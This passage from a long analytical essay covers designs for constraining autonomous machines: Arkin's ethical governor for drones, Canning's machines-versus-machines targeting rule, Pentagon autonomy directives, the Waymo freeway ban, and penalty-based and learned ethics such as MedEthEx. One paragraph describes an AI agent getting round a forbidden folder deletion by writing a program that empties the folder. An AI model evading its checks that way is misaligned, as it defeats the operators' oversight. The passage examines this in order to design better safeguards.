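In the second scenario, an enemy convoy stops with a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a taxi to its south. No prohibition rules out an attack outright, and the obligation to engage convoys applies, so the governor searches for a suitable weapon and release position. It selects the 500-pound bomb and rejects a release position that would damage the hospital, because the laws of war forbid that. It also rules out any position that would damage the apartment building, because the collateral damage would be too high for such a target. It then finds a position that spares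 both buildings and permits the attack, although the taxi's occupants may die.

Arkin and colleagues openly reported this possible death. They explained that no release position removed the risk to civilians entirely, and that the table allowed limited damage for a target of this importance. Their description of that importance varies, from "relatively low" necessity, at level 2, when they introduce targets in the area, to "moderate" later. One level lower, at level 1, the table would have forbidden the attack.

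The drone could also have used a Hellfire missile, which would probably have spared the taxi. In the example figures for an attack on a small convoy, the bomb has a 90 per cent chance of success and can kill civilians within 2,000 feet, while a Hellfire has a 20 per cent chance and endangers civilians only within 20 feet. The algorithm tries the most effective weapon first and stops at the first one it can use acceptably, so it never compared the two. It found the least harmful way to drop the bomb, which may not have been the least harmful way to attack the convoy. A military lawyer might accept the bomb, given how likely the missile was to fail, but somebody should make that choice deliberately and not leave it to the order in which the algorithm tries weapons.

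A separate governor is fairly easy to inspect. An auditor could read every constraint, present the governor with thousands of invented situations and see which constraint decided each one. This would show whether the governor applies its constraints correctly to the evidence it receives. In both scenarios the drone had already identified its targets correctly, so the tests did not check whether that evidence would be right.

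### Whether a machine can tell whom it may attack

Arkin and colleagues assumed that accurate target discrimination was possible in the confusion of war, and called this "a major assumption" of their research. Arkin seems to have become more cautious about it. In January 2008 the security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, reproduced the conclusions of an earlier report by Arkin. Its list of "daunting problems" did not include recognising targets. Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) has a similar list, but adds the need for better target discrimination, especially between combatants and non-combatants.

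Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, denied that the assumption was reasonable. Writing for Scientists for Global Responsibility in winter 2008, he had "grave doubts" about the US Army's plan for an "artificial conscience". He also feared that military publicists would use such projects to calm opposition to autonomous weapons before the weapons were ready. A governor fitted to a weapon that would be fired anyway can only prevent attacks or make them less destructive. But if the prospect of a governor persuades a government to deploy a weapon that it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory, more civilians may die even if the governor works as designed.

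Sharkey (2009), in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, argued that robots could neither discriminate nor ensure a proportionate response. His fullest case came three years later. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, named three things that robots lacked:

- They had no adequate sensing. Cameras and infrared sensors might show that something was human but not much more, and British teenagers could defeat surveillance cameras by wearing hoods.
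- They had no definition of a civilian that a programmer could write as code. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and a protocol of 1977 defines a civilian as somebody who is not a combatant.
- They had no awareness of the battlefield and no common-sense reasoning with which to interpret what they sensed.

Sharkey dismissed the governor as a "back-end system" that depended entirely on information from other systems that nobody had built yet. This was fair, and Arkin's team had said much the same. He was wrong to add that it had no inference engine, since the prototype included a logic interpreter written in the programming language Lisp. But that interpreter could only combine facts that were already labelled.

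The first of his three objections has weakened most, because of the progress in machine perception that Selman described. The other two have lasted better, because a person's legal status often depends on things that no camera can show. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Building a Better WarBot* (2009), gave the example of a tribesman who carries an AK-47 by local custom. A perfect rifle detector would make a machine more likely to kill him. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argued that telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter requires understanding the person's intentions, which no built-in compliance mechanism could do.

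The governor's second test is even harder to meet because it exempts the wounded. The exemption takes a single line in the algorithm, but Sparrow (2016) pointed out in *Robots and respect* that an unconscious soldier on a battlefield may look very like one lying in ambush. A certainty threshold helps only if the machine becomes less certain when it should, because a system that confidently mistakes the unconscious soldier for an ambusher will pass the test.

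### Whether a machine can judge proportionality

Proportionality is a different problem, because a machine could detect everything correctly and still be unable to decide what to do. Sparrow wrote in 2009 that such decisions are extremely complex and depend on context, and that machines seemed unlikely to make them reliably in the foreseeable future. He therefore wanted a human in the loop, meaning that the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it.

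Sharkey divided the question into an easy and a hard problem. The easy problem is choosing and aiming a weapon to minimise collateral damage. The US military already used software called "bugsplat" for this. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. If a target stands near a school with 200 children, he wrote, good software might reduce the deaths from 200 to fifty, but it cannot show that the attack justified those deaths.

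On this division, the governor's search is meant to solve the easy problem, and its table stands in for a solution to the hard one. A person has to rate the value of the target from 1 to 5 before the mission. This leaves the moral judgement with a human being, which could count in the governor's favour, but the value of a target can change while a drone is in the air. According to Sparrow, it depends on what other means of attack are available, what will happen if the target escapes and whether another chance is likely. A convoy that deserved a 2 at take-off may deserve a 1 an hour later, after its side has begun to withdraw.

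Sparrow also objected that the governor treats ethics as a list of clear rules with a clear order of priority. This is a sound objection to the word "ethical", and *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013) makes the same complaint about other names in Arkin's work, such as "guilt" for a number that disables a weapon after enough recorded violations. The objection matters less as a criticism of the device. A lock on a medicine cabinet doesn't understand ethics either, and hospitals are right to fit one. An army could call the component a rule checker and judge it only by whether it stops unlawful attacks.

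### The standard of human conduct

Arkin had a reply that did not require machines to be perfect. He was convinced, he wrote in 2010, that robots could behave more ethically than human soldiers are capable of behaving. Arkin gave six reasons:

- Robots need not protect themselves, so they can hold their fire when they are uncertain.
- They will eventually have sensors better suited to a battlefield than human eyes and ears.
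- They need not feel the fear and anger that cloud soldiers' judgement.
- They can avoid the habit of forcing new information to fit an expected story, which contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the American warship USS Vincennes in 1988.
- They can combine information from many sources faster than a person can.
- They can watch the soldiers beside them and report crimes, which might deter some.

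He supported the comparison with a survey of American troops in Iraq, published by the US Army Surgeon General's office in 2006. About a tenth of the soldiers and marines reported mistreating non-combatants, by damaging property needlessly or by hitting or kicking someone. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and only 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

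These alarming figures justify Arkin's refusal to compare robots with an ideal soldier, but they don't measure how often soldiers shoot the wrong person or how often a robot would. His first reason is the most persuasive, because it requires no advance in perception. A soldier who waits to see whether an approaching person is armed may die, while a robot that waits may only be damaged. However, the commander still decides how certain the robot must be before it fires, and may not want to lose an expensive machine. Arkin also listed motives for killing civilians in war, including revenge, punishment and strategic advantage. A robot has no desire for revenge, but commanders often give orders for the sake of punishment or strategic advantage, and the governor takes its rules of engagement from commanders.

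Sparrow rejected the standard itself. He argued that an army could not excuse deliberately or negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that other armies kill three. We can reasonably demand that soldiers never attack civilians, even though we know some will. In his view, Arkin's argument works only if the number of dead civilians is all that matters.

Sparrow is right about deliberate killing, but his argument is weaker for honest mistakes, since every army makes them and the law does not demand perfection. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) campaigns against these weapons, yet ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* asks whether a machine might sometimes discriminate as well as a person or better, if we do not expect perfection from people. The Royal Academy of Engineering made much the same argument for driverless cars. But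 driverless cars can build up a safety record on public roads, where the police and insurers count the crashes. Nobody has an equivalent record for autonomous attacks, and an army at war has little reason to publish one.

Several of Arkin's reasons also support a less radical machine, in which the governor sits between a human gunner and the gun. The governor has no fear or anger, whoever proposes the shot, so it could block some of the gunner's crimes and mistakes, while the gunner would still refuse targets that the machine had misread. This arrangement is slower than full autonomy, and if the gunner has to be there in person, it also loses Arkin's advantage that nobody's life is at stake. It would suit drones well, because their crews already sit out of danger.

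### Whether anybody has used one

No armed force appears to have fielded an ethical governor. Arkin called the work very preliminary in 2010, and in 2013 *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* described ethical robot soldiers as conjecture. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin (2013) still argued that such machines might follow the law more consistently than people and that a ban was premature. Only the governor's damage estimate had a counterpart in service, "Bugsplat", which helped people choose a weapon but could not block their choice.

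The general arrangement has done much better in software. By 2025 and 2026, companies commonly placed a check between an AI agent and its tools. When the agent tries to run a command, send an email or spend money, separate software allows the action, blocks it or passes it to a person. Some checks use written rules, as KAoS did, and involve the same choice between permitting and forbidding actions by default. A list of forbidden commands leaves the agent useful but will miss whatever its author did not think of. A list of permitted commands is safer but blocks so many requests that users are tempted to switch the check off.

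Written rules also don't reliably capture what a command will do. If a rule forbids an agent to delete a folder, the agent may write a small program that empties it instead. Some developers therefore use a second AI model to judge the likely effect of each request. This model can recognise a harmful program that isn't on any list. But the governor's main attraction was that an inspector could read the rules and predict the result. That is lost with a second model, which may also make the same mistakes as the first.

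Checking one action at a time also misses harm that builds up, as with Friday's repeated delays. The published algorithm for the ethical governor has the same gap, because it evaluates each attack separately and doesn't add up casualties across attacks. Ten attacks, each with a taxi nearby, could all pass at level 2.

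## Limits on targets, places and tasks

The ethical governor relied on other components and people for its hardest judgements. Another option is to restrict the machine's job so that it requires little judgement. The machine may attack only some kinds of target, work only in some places or do only some tasks, and people make the remaining decisions.

### Machines against machines

In 2006 John Canning, a chief engineer at the US Navy's weapons research centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, proposed limiting what armed robots could target on their own. In his slides, *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, he summed up the idea as "let the machines target other machines" and "let men target men". A robot would find and destroy the enemy's weapons by itself, and would need a human operator only when attacking people.

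Canning's main worry was cost. Armed forces kept an operator in the loop for every shot, to avoid killing someone by accident. He complained that this effectively "welded" an operator to each armed machine, a "performance- and cost-killer" for anyone who wanted to use many of them. If fifty robots need fifty operators, the navy saves no labour, and each robot still has to wait for a person to decide. Canning concluded that armed, fully autonomous machines could never come into wide use without a rule like his. He proposed the restriction so that more autonomous weapons could be used, which matters when judging how strict it is.

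The rule also had a legal purpose. The Pentagon reviews the legality of every weapon it acquires, and Canning thought that the critical issue for an autonomous one was whether it could discriminate. His slides ask how a machine would tell a cruise ship from a warship, or people who are "just mad at you" from a determined enemy. Weapons looked easier to recognise than intentions. He set out the law and his own restriction in two small grids, which fit into one table:

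| People | Equipment | What the law allows | What an autonomous machine may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful target | Lawful target | Target both | Target the equipment but not the people |
| Not a lawful target | Lawful target | Target the equipment | Target the equipment |
| Lawful target | Not a lawful target | Target the people | Nothing ("won't target") |
| Not a lawful target | Not a lawful target | Nothing ("can't target") | Nothing ("can't target") |

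The restriction changes only the two rows in which the people are lawful targets. Canning writes that the machine "can't" attack civilians, which is a legal limit, but "won't" attack soldiers, which is only a policy. A commander could drop that policy without breaking the law.

Canning expected that commanders would sometimes want to attack people, for example to disable an enemy's leadership. He therefore proposed a "Dial-a-Level" control, which would switch a robot from acting alone to being operated remotely by a person. A robot acting alone would warn the enemy that it was about to attack his weapon, and might use a non-lethal device to drive him away from it. He would die if he kept using the weapon instead of abandoning it.

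Under Canning's rule, the simulated drone in Arkin's tests would not have attacked the funeral, unless it counted the soldiers' rifles as targets. It could still have bombed the convoy beside the taxi, because vehicles are equipment. The rule removes much of the problem of discrimination but does not address proportionality, because someone must still decide how many bystander deaths would be acceptable to destroy a truck.

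### The precedents

Canning argued that the United States had already accepted the principle, and cited five weapons:

- The Tomahawk anti-ship missile, in service from 1983 to about 1992, flew towards the expected position of an enemy ship and then searched for it along a winding path.
- The CAPTOR mine, in service from 1979 to 2000, listened for submarines, ignored surface ships and launched a homing torpedo.
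- Aegis, the combat system on many American warships, has an "Auto-Special" mode that can handle an air attack from detection to the decision to fire again.
- Phalanx does much the same at close range.
- Patriot can also work with nobody involved, which is useful against a missile that covers about a mile every second.

He wrote that all of them target the enemy's bow or arrow "but not the archer", whose death would be only a side effect.

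These precedents show that the navy and army trusted machines to pick targets within a narrow class. They give less support to the distinction between weapons and people. An incoming missile has nobody aboard, but a torpedo that sinks a submarine kills the crew along with destroying the weapon. The Register's *New Laws of Robotics proposed for US kill-bots* doubted that radar could reliably tell a crewed jet from a missile, and pointed out that a ship might not survive the delay of asking a person. The precedents also come mostly from the sea and the sky, where objects are few and mostly large, which makes the search much easier than it is for a robot looking for rifles in a town.

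Canning's comparison with landmines works better. He noted that most of the world had given up anti-personnel mines, while anti-tank mines were much less controversial. He attributed this to anti-personnel mines staying lethal for decades, but anti-tank mines can last as long, so their better reputation probably owes something to what they target. An anti-tank mine usually needs far more weight than a footstep to set it off. This threshold is the simplest form of target limit, and an inspector can test it with a set of weights. However, it does not protect civilians in heavy vehicles such as buses, which can also set off the mine.

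### A person holding a rifle

The rule is hardest to apply to a weapon that somebody is carrying. In *Robot Rules of War*, Trimble imagined a robot that spots an insurgent with an AK-47. The robot may destroy the AK-47, and if the insurgent dies as well, his death is "collateral damage". The Register also concluded, in ruder terms, that the robot could disarm people by killing them and taking their guns.

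Canning had a legal opinion on this point from Major R. Craig Burton, a US Air Force officer at the Judge Advocate General's Legal Center and School, which trains military lawyers. Burton explained that American forces may target objects or people only when they are military objectives, although they may destroy other things as collateral damage. In many situations they could therefore target the person holding the gun, the gun or both, and "legally there's no difference".

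Burton seems to be right about the case he was describing, an enemy fighter whom the law already allows soldiers to kill. But if there is no legal difference, aiming at the rifle gives the fighter no extra protection and only changes how his death is described. Calling the rifle the target matters more if the person holding it is not a lawful target. A civilian's death would have to be proportionate to the gain from destroying one rifle, and it is hard to imagine a case in which it would be.

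The robot also can't tell by sight alone whether a rifle is a military objective. Sparrow's tribesman, who carries an AK-47 by local custom, has the same gun as the insurgent. Whether the gun is a lawful target depends on who is holding it, so the robot would still have to make the judgement about people that Canning hoped to avoid. It would also have to recognise when a fighter surrenders. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note from a British group that campaigns on weapons law, lists those whom attackers must spare, including anyone who is unconscious or has clearly expressed an intention to surrender. A soldier may raise his hands with a rifle still slung across his back, and a machine that looks only for rifles would not check for raised hands.

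Canning's warning would help some of these people, if they heard it, understood it and had time to obey. The Register noted that a crew can run from a tank or an artillery piece and let the robot blow it up, but that this might not work so well with a personal weapon like an AK-47. The slides also make an exception for self-protection, allowing the robots to "kill the source" of incoming fire because hostile intent was already established. Canning did not specify whether the source was the gun or the gunner, and a shot aimed at a rifle would probably also hit the person firing it.

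The rule therefore works quite well for missiles, radars and empty vehicles, but poorly for anything a person carries. Israel's Harpy drone, for example, has been able to detect and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). The rule was less useful against the insurgents American forces were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan when Canning wrote, because they had many rifles and few radars.

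### The clause on selecting humans as targets

The Pentagon did not adopt the proposal at the time. Trimble reported that legal representatives in the Office of the Secretary of Defense disavowed any knowledge of or interest in it. Six years later, something similar appeared in the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The directive allowed autonomous weapons under human supervision to select and attack targets, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets", but only to defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against attacks that came very fast or in large numbers.

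This permission is narrower than Canning wanted. It covers Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, but not a fleet of robots roaming a battlefield in search of weapons. The directive doesn't credit him, and its drafters may simply have described the defensive systems the armed forces already had.

The clause also did not forbid machines to target people. It defined a class of weapons that could go through the ordinary approval process. Any lethal autonomous weapon outside that class needed approval from two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development and again before use. The deputy secretary could waive most of their checks in an urgent military need, but not the legal review. Defense One's *When May a Robot Kill?* (2023) reminded readers that the Pentagon had no hard rule against lethal autonomous weapons. In 2019, a spokesperson told Breaking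 Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review.

The revised directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), kept the rule but reworded it. The exempt weapons may now attack "materiel targets", meaning equipment. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 text, judged in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the substance was the same.

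But the class of exempt weapons grew. In 2012 an exempt weapon had to be in the same place as the people it defended, who could switch it off by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version dropped that requirement. It also let such weapons defend uncrewed vehicles and ships. As Scharre noticed, it omitted for this use the condition that they act only in local defence against urgent or massed attacks. In return, the Pentagon tightened another limit. Every autonomous weapon must now complete its attacks within a geographic area, as well as a period of time, that fits the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get an operator's input.

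Limits on targets can also become unclear during a mission. The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a swarm of drones that sets out to attack a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may now search for them and attack them one at a time. If it may, the drones have to identify which tanks belonged to the original group, and the operator's choice has much less influence on what they attack.

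The directive's wording may change again. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. Campaigners want a firmer limit, and Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) recommends a legal prohibition on systems that would target people. This is nearly the same line that Canning drew to make autonomous weapons acceptable, but Article 36 would use it to outlaw some of them.

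### Fences and flight permits

Civilian engineers had relied on limits of place for much longer. They usually made a factory robot safe by putting a fence around it. Under ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, a barrier or sensor keeps people out of the robot's working space, and opening the gate stops the machine. If a technician goes inside to teach the robot a movement, the robot must move no faster than 250 millimetres a second, so that the technician has time to get out of the way.

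A fenced robot doesn't need to recognise people. It can swing a car door through the air at full speed because nobody is inside the fence. The drawback is that fences take up floor space and reduce flexibility, since a person and a fenced robot can't easily work on the same part. Manufacturers wanted them to, and later standards allowed more use of robots that work beside people without a fence, relying on sensors and force limits instead. Those robots are more useful, but their safety depends on more things working correctly.

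In the late 2000s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept unmanned aircraft apart from other traffic by issuing permits case by case. A police force or university that wanted to fly one had to apply for a permit, which typically fixed the area, the height and the precautions, such as an observer to watch for other aircraft. This let the FAA allow flights over an empty range without deciding whether drones were safe in general, but the process was slow and could not handle thousands of applicants. In 2016 the FAA replaced individual permits for most small commercial drones with a general rule that let them fly if they stayed low and within sight of the pilot.

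### Driverless cars on approved roads

Regulators treat driverless cars similarly. In California, no car may drive itself on public roads except as the state permits, and the Department of Motor Vehicles kept this default in its draft regulations (California DMV, 2025). KAoS's designers called this kind of default a "tyranny". A company applies for a permit that covers particular areas and conditions, and its cars stay within them.

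The areas covered by the permits have grown quickly. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, was at first limited to the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose in Northern California, and mainly to the city of Los Angeles in the south. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that the DMV enlarged both areas on 21 November 2025. That month Waymo also began offering the public freeway rides, on which its cars generally travel at up to the speed limit, often 65 miles an hour. eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* adds that the company had coordinated closely with the California Highway Patrol.

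Roadworks soon caused problems for Waymo's cars on freeways. According to SFist (2026), a passenger in the San Francisco Bay Area posted in May 2026 that his Waymo had "blasted through cones" on a closed freeway and sped past construction trucks with the police behind it. This was one frightened passenger's account, but Waymo also reported several cases of its cars driving on closed sections, and it suspended freeway rides. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reports that the company later resumed them, beginning in Phoenix.

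On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). At about the same time, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were forming a blockade on Interstate 280. On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the DMV's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety" and its complaint that the cars entered the closure despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. To return, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

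*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the ban covers Waymo's permit for driverless testing as well as its permit for public service, so the company can't keep using the state's freeways by calling the drives tests. Waymo replied that there had been no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway driving in the rest of the country. Its cars had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Rides on city streets continued.

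A construction closure is also a limit on place, but workers move it from night to night with cones and trucks. To obey it, a car has to recognise the cones and interpret them correctly. The company can draw a permit's boundary on the car's map in advance, so the car does not have to detect it on the road. The DMV in effect replaced a limit that the cars had failed to interpret with a cruder one that they could hardly misread. The cruder limit also rules out every freeway trip, including the great majority on which no closure would have been in the way.

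California has also tried to make temporary limits easier for machines to follow. Under the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, officials can close an area to driverless cars during a public safety incident. Cars already inside must leave, no others may enter, and a company whose cars do not comply may have its permit restricted or suspended. This could work well for a fire or a police siege, where someone in charge knows to send the notice, but it would not help with a closure that nobody had reported.

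### Easy to inspect and easy to loosen

An inspector can check these limits without understanding the machine or reading its software. A police officer can see when a driverless car is on a freeway, and the car's location records will confirm it. A factory inspector can open the gate and see whether the robot stops. Even Canning's rule would be fairly easy to audit when the targets are missiles and radars, since his robots were to record their sensor data before and during each attack. He wanted the recordings as evidence in case an enemy tricked a robot into killing the wrong people, but they would also reveal the robot's own mistakes.

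The same simplicity makes the limits easy to change. An engineer who wants a planner to weigh harms differently may have to rebuild and retest it, while an official can enlarge a permitted area by redrawing a map. With Canning's dial, changing the limit would take one turn. Some weapons are already close to this. Anduril's Altius drones can find targets and carry out a whole attack themselves, according to Just Security, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision to strike. An army that was losing a war, or whose radio links kept failing, might quickly change that procedure.

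There is also steady pressure to loosen these limits. The owner of a fenced robot pays for the fence every day, and Waymo loses fares on every freeway trip it can't offer. Nobody can identify the people a limit saved, because their accidents didn't happen. Each month without an accident looks like evidence that the limit is unnecessary, although the limit may be why there were no accidents.

Loosening these limits is often still reasonable. A regulator can't learn whether a driverless car can handle busy streets if the car never leaves a few quiet ones, but can find out by widening the area in stages. Who can reverse the change matters more. California reversed it six days after the incident on Route 101, because the DMV, not the company, controls the permit. The threat of losing a permit is also credible, since Cruise, another robotaxi company, lost its permits for deployment and driverless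 testing, as a California State Assembly paper notes. The Pentagon writes its own directive and grants its own exceptions, so no outside body can withdraw its permission as the DMV can withdraw a company's.

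## Steering behaviour with weights, duties and training

A designer who finds a limit like California's freeway ban too wasteful can leave every road open and assign a penalty to the risky ones. The machine then adds up the advantages and drawbacks of each action and chooses the one with the best total.

In the late 2000s engineers mostly set such biases by hand, though a few researchers tried to have machines learn them. Developers now steer the most capable AI systems mainly through training, so the arithmetic behind a bias matters more than it did then.

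### Three routes for a delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a customer in three ways. A short cut through a crowded market takes 10 minutes, with a 2 per cent chance of hitting someone. A side street takes 14 minutes, with a 0.1 per cent chance. A fenced path round the edge of town takes 20 minutes and carries no risk. Let *t* be the journey time in minutes and *r* the probability of a collision. The designers can write the robot's instruction in either of two forms:

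- *Hard limit:* among the routes where r ≤ L, choose the one with the smallest t.
- *Bias:* among all the routes, choose the one with the smallest t + λr.

L is the highest risk the designers allow, and λ (lambda) is the penalty for a collision, expressed in minutes. With the penalty included, the totals are 10 + 0.02λ minutes for the market, 14 + 0.001λ for the side street and 20 for the path. The side street has a lower total than the market when λ exceeds about 211 minutes (0.019λ > 4), and the path has a lower total than the side street when λ exceeds 6,000 minutes (0.001λ > 6).

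| Penalty per collision (minutes) | Cost of market | Cost of side street | Cost of path | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.0 | 14.1 | 20 | Market |
| 211 | 14.22 | 14.21 | 20 | Side street |
| 1,000 | 30 | 15 | 20 | Side street |
| 6,000 | 130 | 20 | 20 | Side street or path |
| 10,000 | 210 | 24 | 20 | Path |

With a penalty of 211 minutes, running somebody over counts as no worse than arriving three and a half hours late. Few designers would choose that figure if they saw this comparison, but an engineer who simply adjusts λ until the robot stops using the market will settle on about that number and may never work out what it implies.

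A hard limit of 0.5 per cent excludes the market, whatever the penalty, so a robot with this limit takes the side street, the fastest route left. Depending on the numbers, a penalty can be stricter than the limit. A robot with a penalty of 10,000 minutes takes the path and hits nobody, whereas a company that makes 1,000 deliveries a day by the side street will hit about one person a day, even though every trip respects the limit.

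The limit can also fail when an error puts the estimated risk just below it. If the software wrongly estimates the market's risk at 0.4 per cent, the limited robot goes through the crowd, because the market is now the fastest permitted route. The robot with the 10,000-minute penalty adds 40 minutes to the market route for that risk and still avoids it.

The order reverses when a flood closes the side street and the path. The limited robot has no permitted route and stays in the depot. The penalised robot goes through the market, even if the penalty for harm is a million minutes, because it has no other option. The designers can prevent this by adding "stay in the depot" to the list of options, but they must then set a penalty for failing to deliver as well as one for doing harm. If a failed delivery counts as 60 minutes, the robot stays in once the penalty for harm passes 2,500 minutes. If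 the parcel is urgent medicine and failing to deliver it counts as 600 minutes, the robot will drive through the crowd at any penalty for harm below 29,500 minutes.

Designers can also combine the two instructions by removing routes above a maximum risk and applying a penalty to the rest. The ethical governor does this with weapons and release positions.

### A patient who refuses treatment

The delivery robot's designers measured everything in minutes, but doctors and nurses often have to choose between things with no common unit, such as a patient's health and freedom to refuse treatment. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, tried to have a program learn from examples how to make that choice. They and Chris Armen described the program, MedEthEx, in 2006.

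The Andersons started from the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of a *prima facie* duty, which a person must follow unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a particular case. The Andersons hoped to derive one from ethicists' judgments, and considered only one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended. The worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

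The program scores the health worker's two options, trying again to change a patient's mind or accepting the refusal, on three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. Scores run from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. In one example, a man refuses an antibiotic and will probably die without it. If he refuses out of an irrational fear of medicine, trying again scores +2 on avoiding harm, +2 on doing good and −1 on autonomy, while accepting scores −2, −2 and +1. The worker should therefore try again. If he refuses because of a long-standing religious belief, the choice is fully his own, so accepting scores +2 on autonomy and the worker should accept.

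This dilemma allowed 18 combinations of scores. The Andersons gave the program four of them, with the correct verdicts. The program used inductive logic programming, which searches for a general logical rule that fits all the examples and none of the counterexamples. It learned that a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or forgo a great deal of good. This rule also gave the verdicts that ethicists favoured in the other 14 combinations.

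No fixed set of weights could have produced the same rule. A worker who tries again gives up two points of autonomy if the patient's choice is partly constrained and three if it is free. The rule treats even a minor harm as outweighing the two points. A grave harm scores twice as much as a minor one, so with fixed weights it would outweigh four points, and therefore three. But the rule that the program reached by weighing duties works as a hard limit, because the worker may never challenge a free choice, even to prevent a death.

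An advantage of the method is that anyone can read the rule and argue with it. The Andersons believed that ethicists had followed this principle without writing it down. However, assigning the scores still requires difficult judgement. Someone has to decide whether fear has taken away this man's freedom to choose, much as the ethical governor relies on something else to identify a figure as a combatant. Four examples were enough only because there were 18 possibilities and the ethicists agreed about them. A ward presents far more possibilities than that, and ethicists disagree about many other cases.

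The Andersons later put a similar learned principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot that reminded people to take their medicine. The estimated harm from a missed dose grew with time, and once it outweighed the person's wish to be left alone, the robot alerted a doctor.

### A robot that counts its mistakes

MedEthEx finished learning before it gave any advice, whereas Ronald Arkin wanted an armed robot to keep adjusting during a mission, but only towards more restraint. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe an "ethical adaptor" that works alongside the governor and keeps a number called *guilt*. The number rises when an attack does more damage than the robot predicted, or when people on its own side criticise its conduct. They stress that the robot feels nothing. The number can't fall during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor.

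After each attack, the robot compares the damage it can detect or learn about with its own forecast. If the excess passes a set threshold, the adaptor adds

guilt = a × (H − θ)

H is a weighted total of the harm done, adjusted for any criticism from the operator. θ (theta) is a threshold set for each robot before the mission. The factor *a* lies between 0 and 1 and is lower for missions of greater military importance.

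In a simulated test, an unmanned rotorcraft patrols between two kill zones with guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. It bombs an enemy unit after predicting no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings. Friendly troops then find two dead non-combatants, and the robot observes that the blast has badly damaged a civilian building. The adaptor treats each underestimate as an error of one step:

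| Harm | Amount | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | 0 | Infinite | 0 |
| Non-combatant casualties | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Non-combatant casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed | 1 step | 50 | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's importance allowed | 1 step | 25 | 25 |

The mission is moderately important, so *a* is 0.75, and the attack adds 0.75 × 77, or 57.75. Each class of weapon has its own guilt threshold, lowest for the most destructive class. When guilt passes a class's threshold, the adaptor switches off that class for the rest of the mission. At the maximum, here 100, it switches off all weapons, and the robot can only do work such as reconnaissance until people have reviewed the mission.

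Arkin and colleagues chose all these figures arbitrarily to test the mechanism, but two features of the design do not depend on the exact values. First, the infinite weight turns a bias into a hard limit, as Friday's infinite penalty did, so one friendly casualty disarms the robot. Second, the adaptor adds guilt mainly for failing to predict deaths. The two deaths contribute 2 of the 77 points, and the failure to predict them contributes 50. If the robot had predicted both deaths, and the target had been important enough to allow them, the robot's own assessment would have added no guilt.

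The adaptor therefore only partly closes the governor's gap in handling casualties that build up across attacks. The factor *a* is another concern because it makes the adaptor restrain the robot least on the most important missions, when commanders are probably most willing to accept civilian deaths. The adaptor also works only if the robot learns what harm it has done. In the test, the robot learned of the dead from friendly troops close enough to find them, but a drone far behind enemy lines would often have no such help.

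The one-way design is still a good idea. A machine that learns from success as well as failure may take more risks after an inspection than it did before. An inspector who approves Arkin's robot before take-off knows that it can only lose permissions afterwards, unless an operator intervenes. Developers could use the same design outside war. For example, a software agent could lose access to a company's payment system after an unexpected loss and regain it only when a person has investigated the cause.

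### Principles from above, lessons from below

Wallach and Allen sorted projects like these into three kinds in their book *Moral Machines*, which came out at about the time the AAAI panel began work. In a *top-down* design, engineers program an ethical theory or a set of rules into the machine. In a *bottom-up* design, the machine learns acceptable behaviour from experience and correction, roughly as a child does. A *hybrid* combines the two. The ethical governor is top-down. MedEthEx is a hybrid, because its duties came from moral philosophy and their order of priority came from cases.

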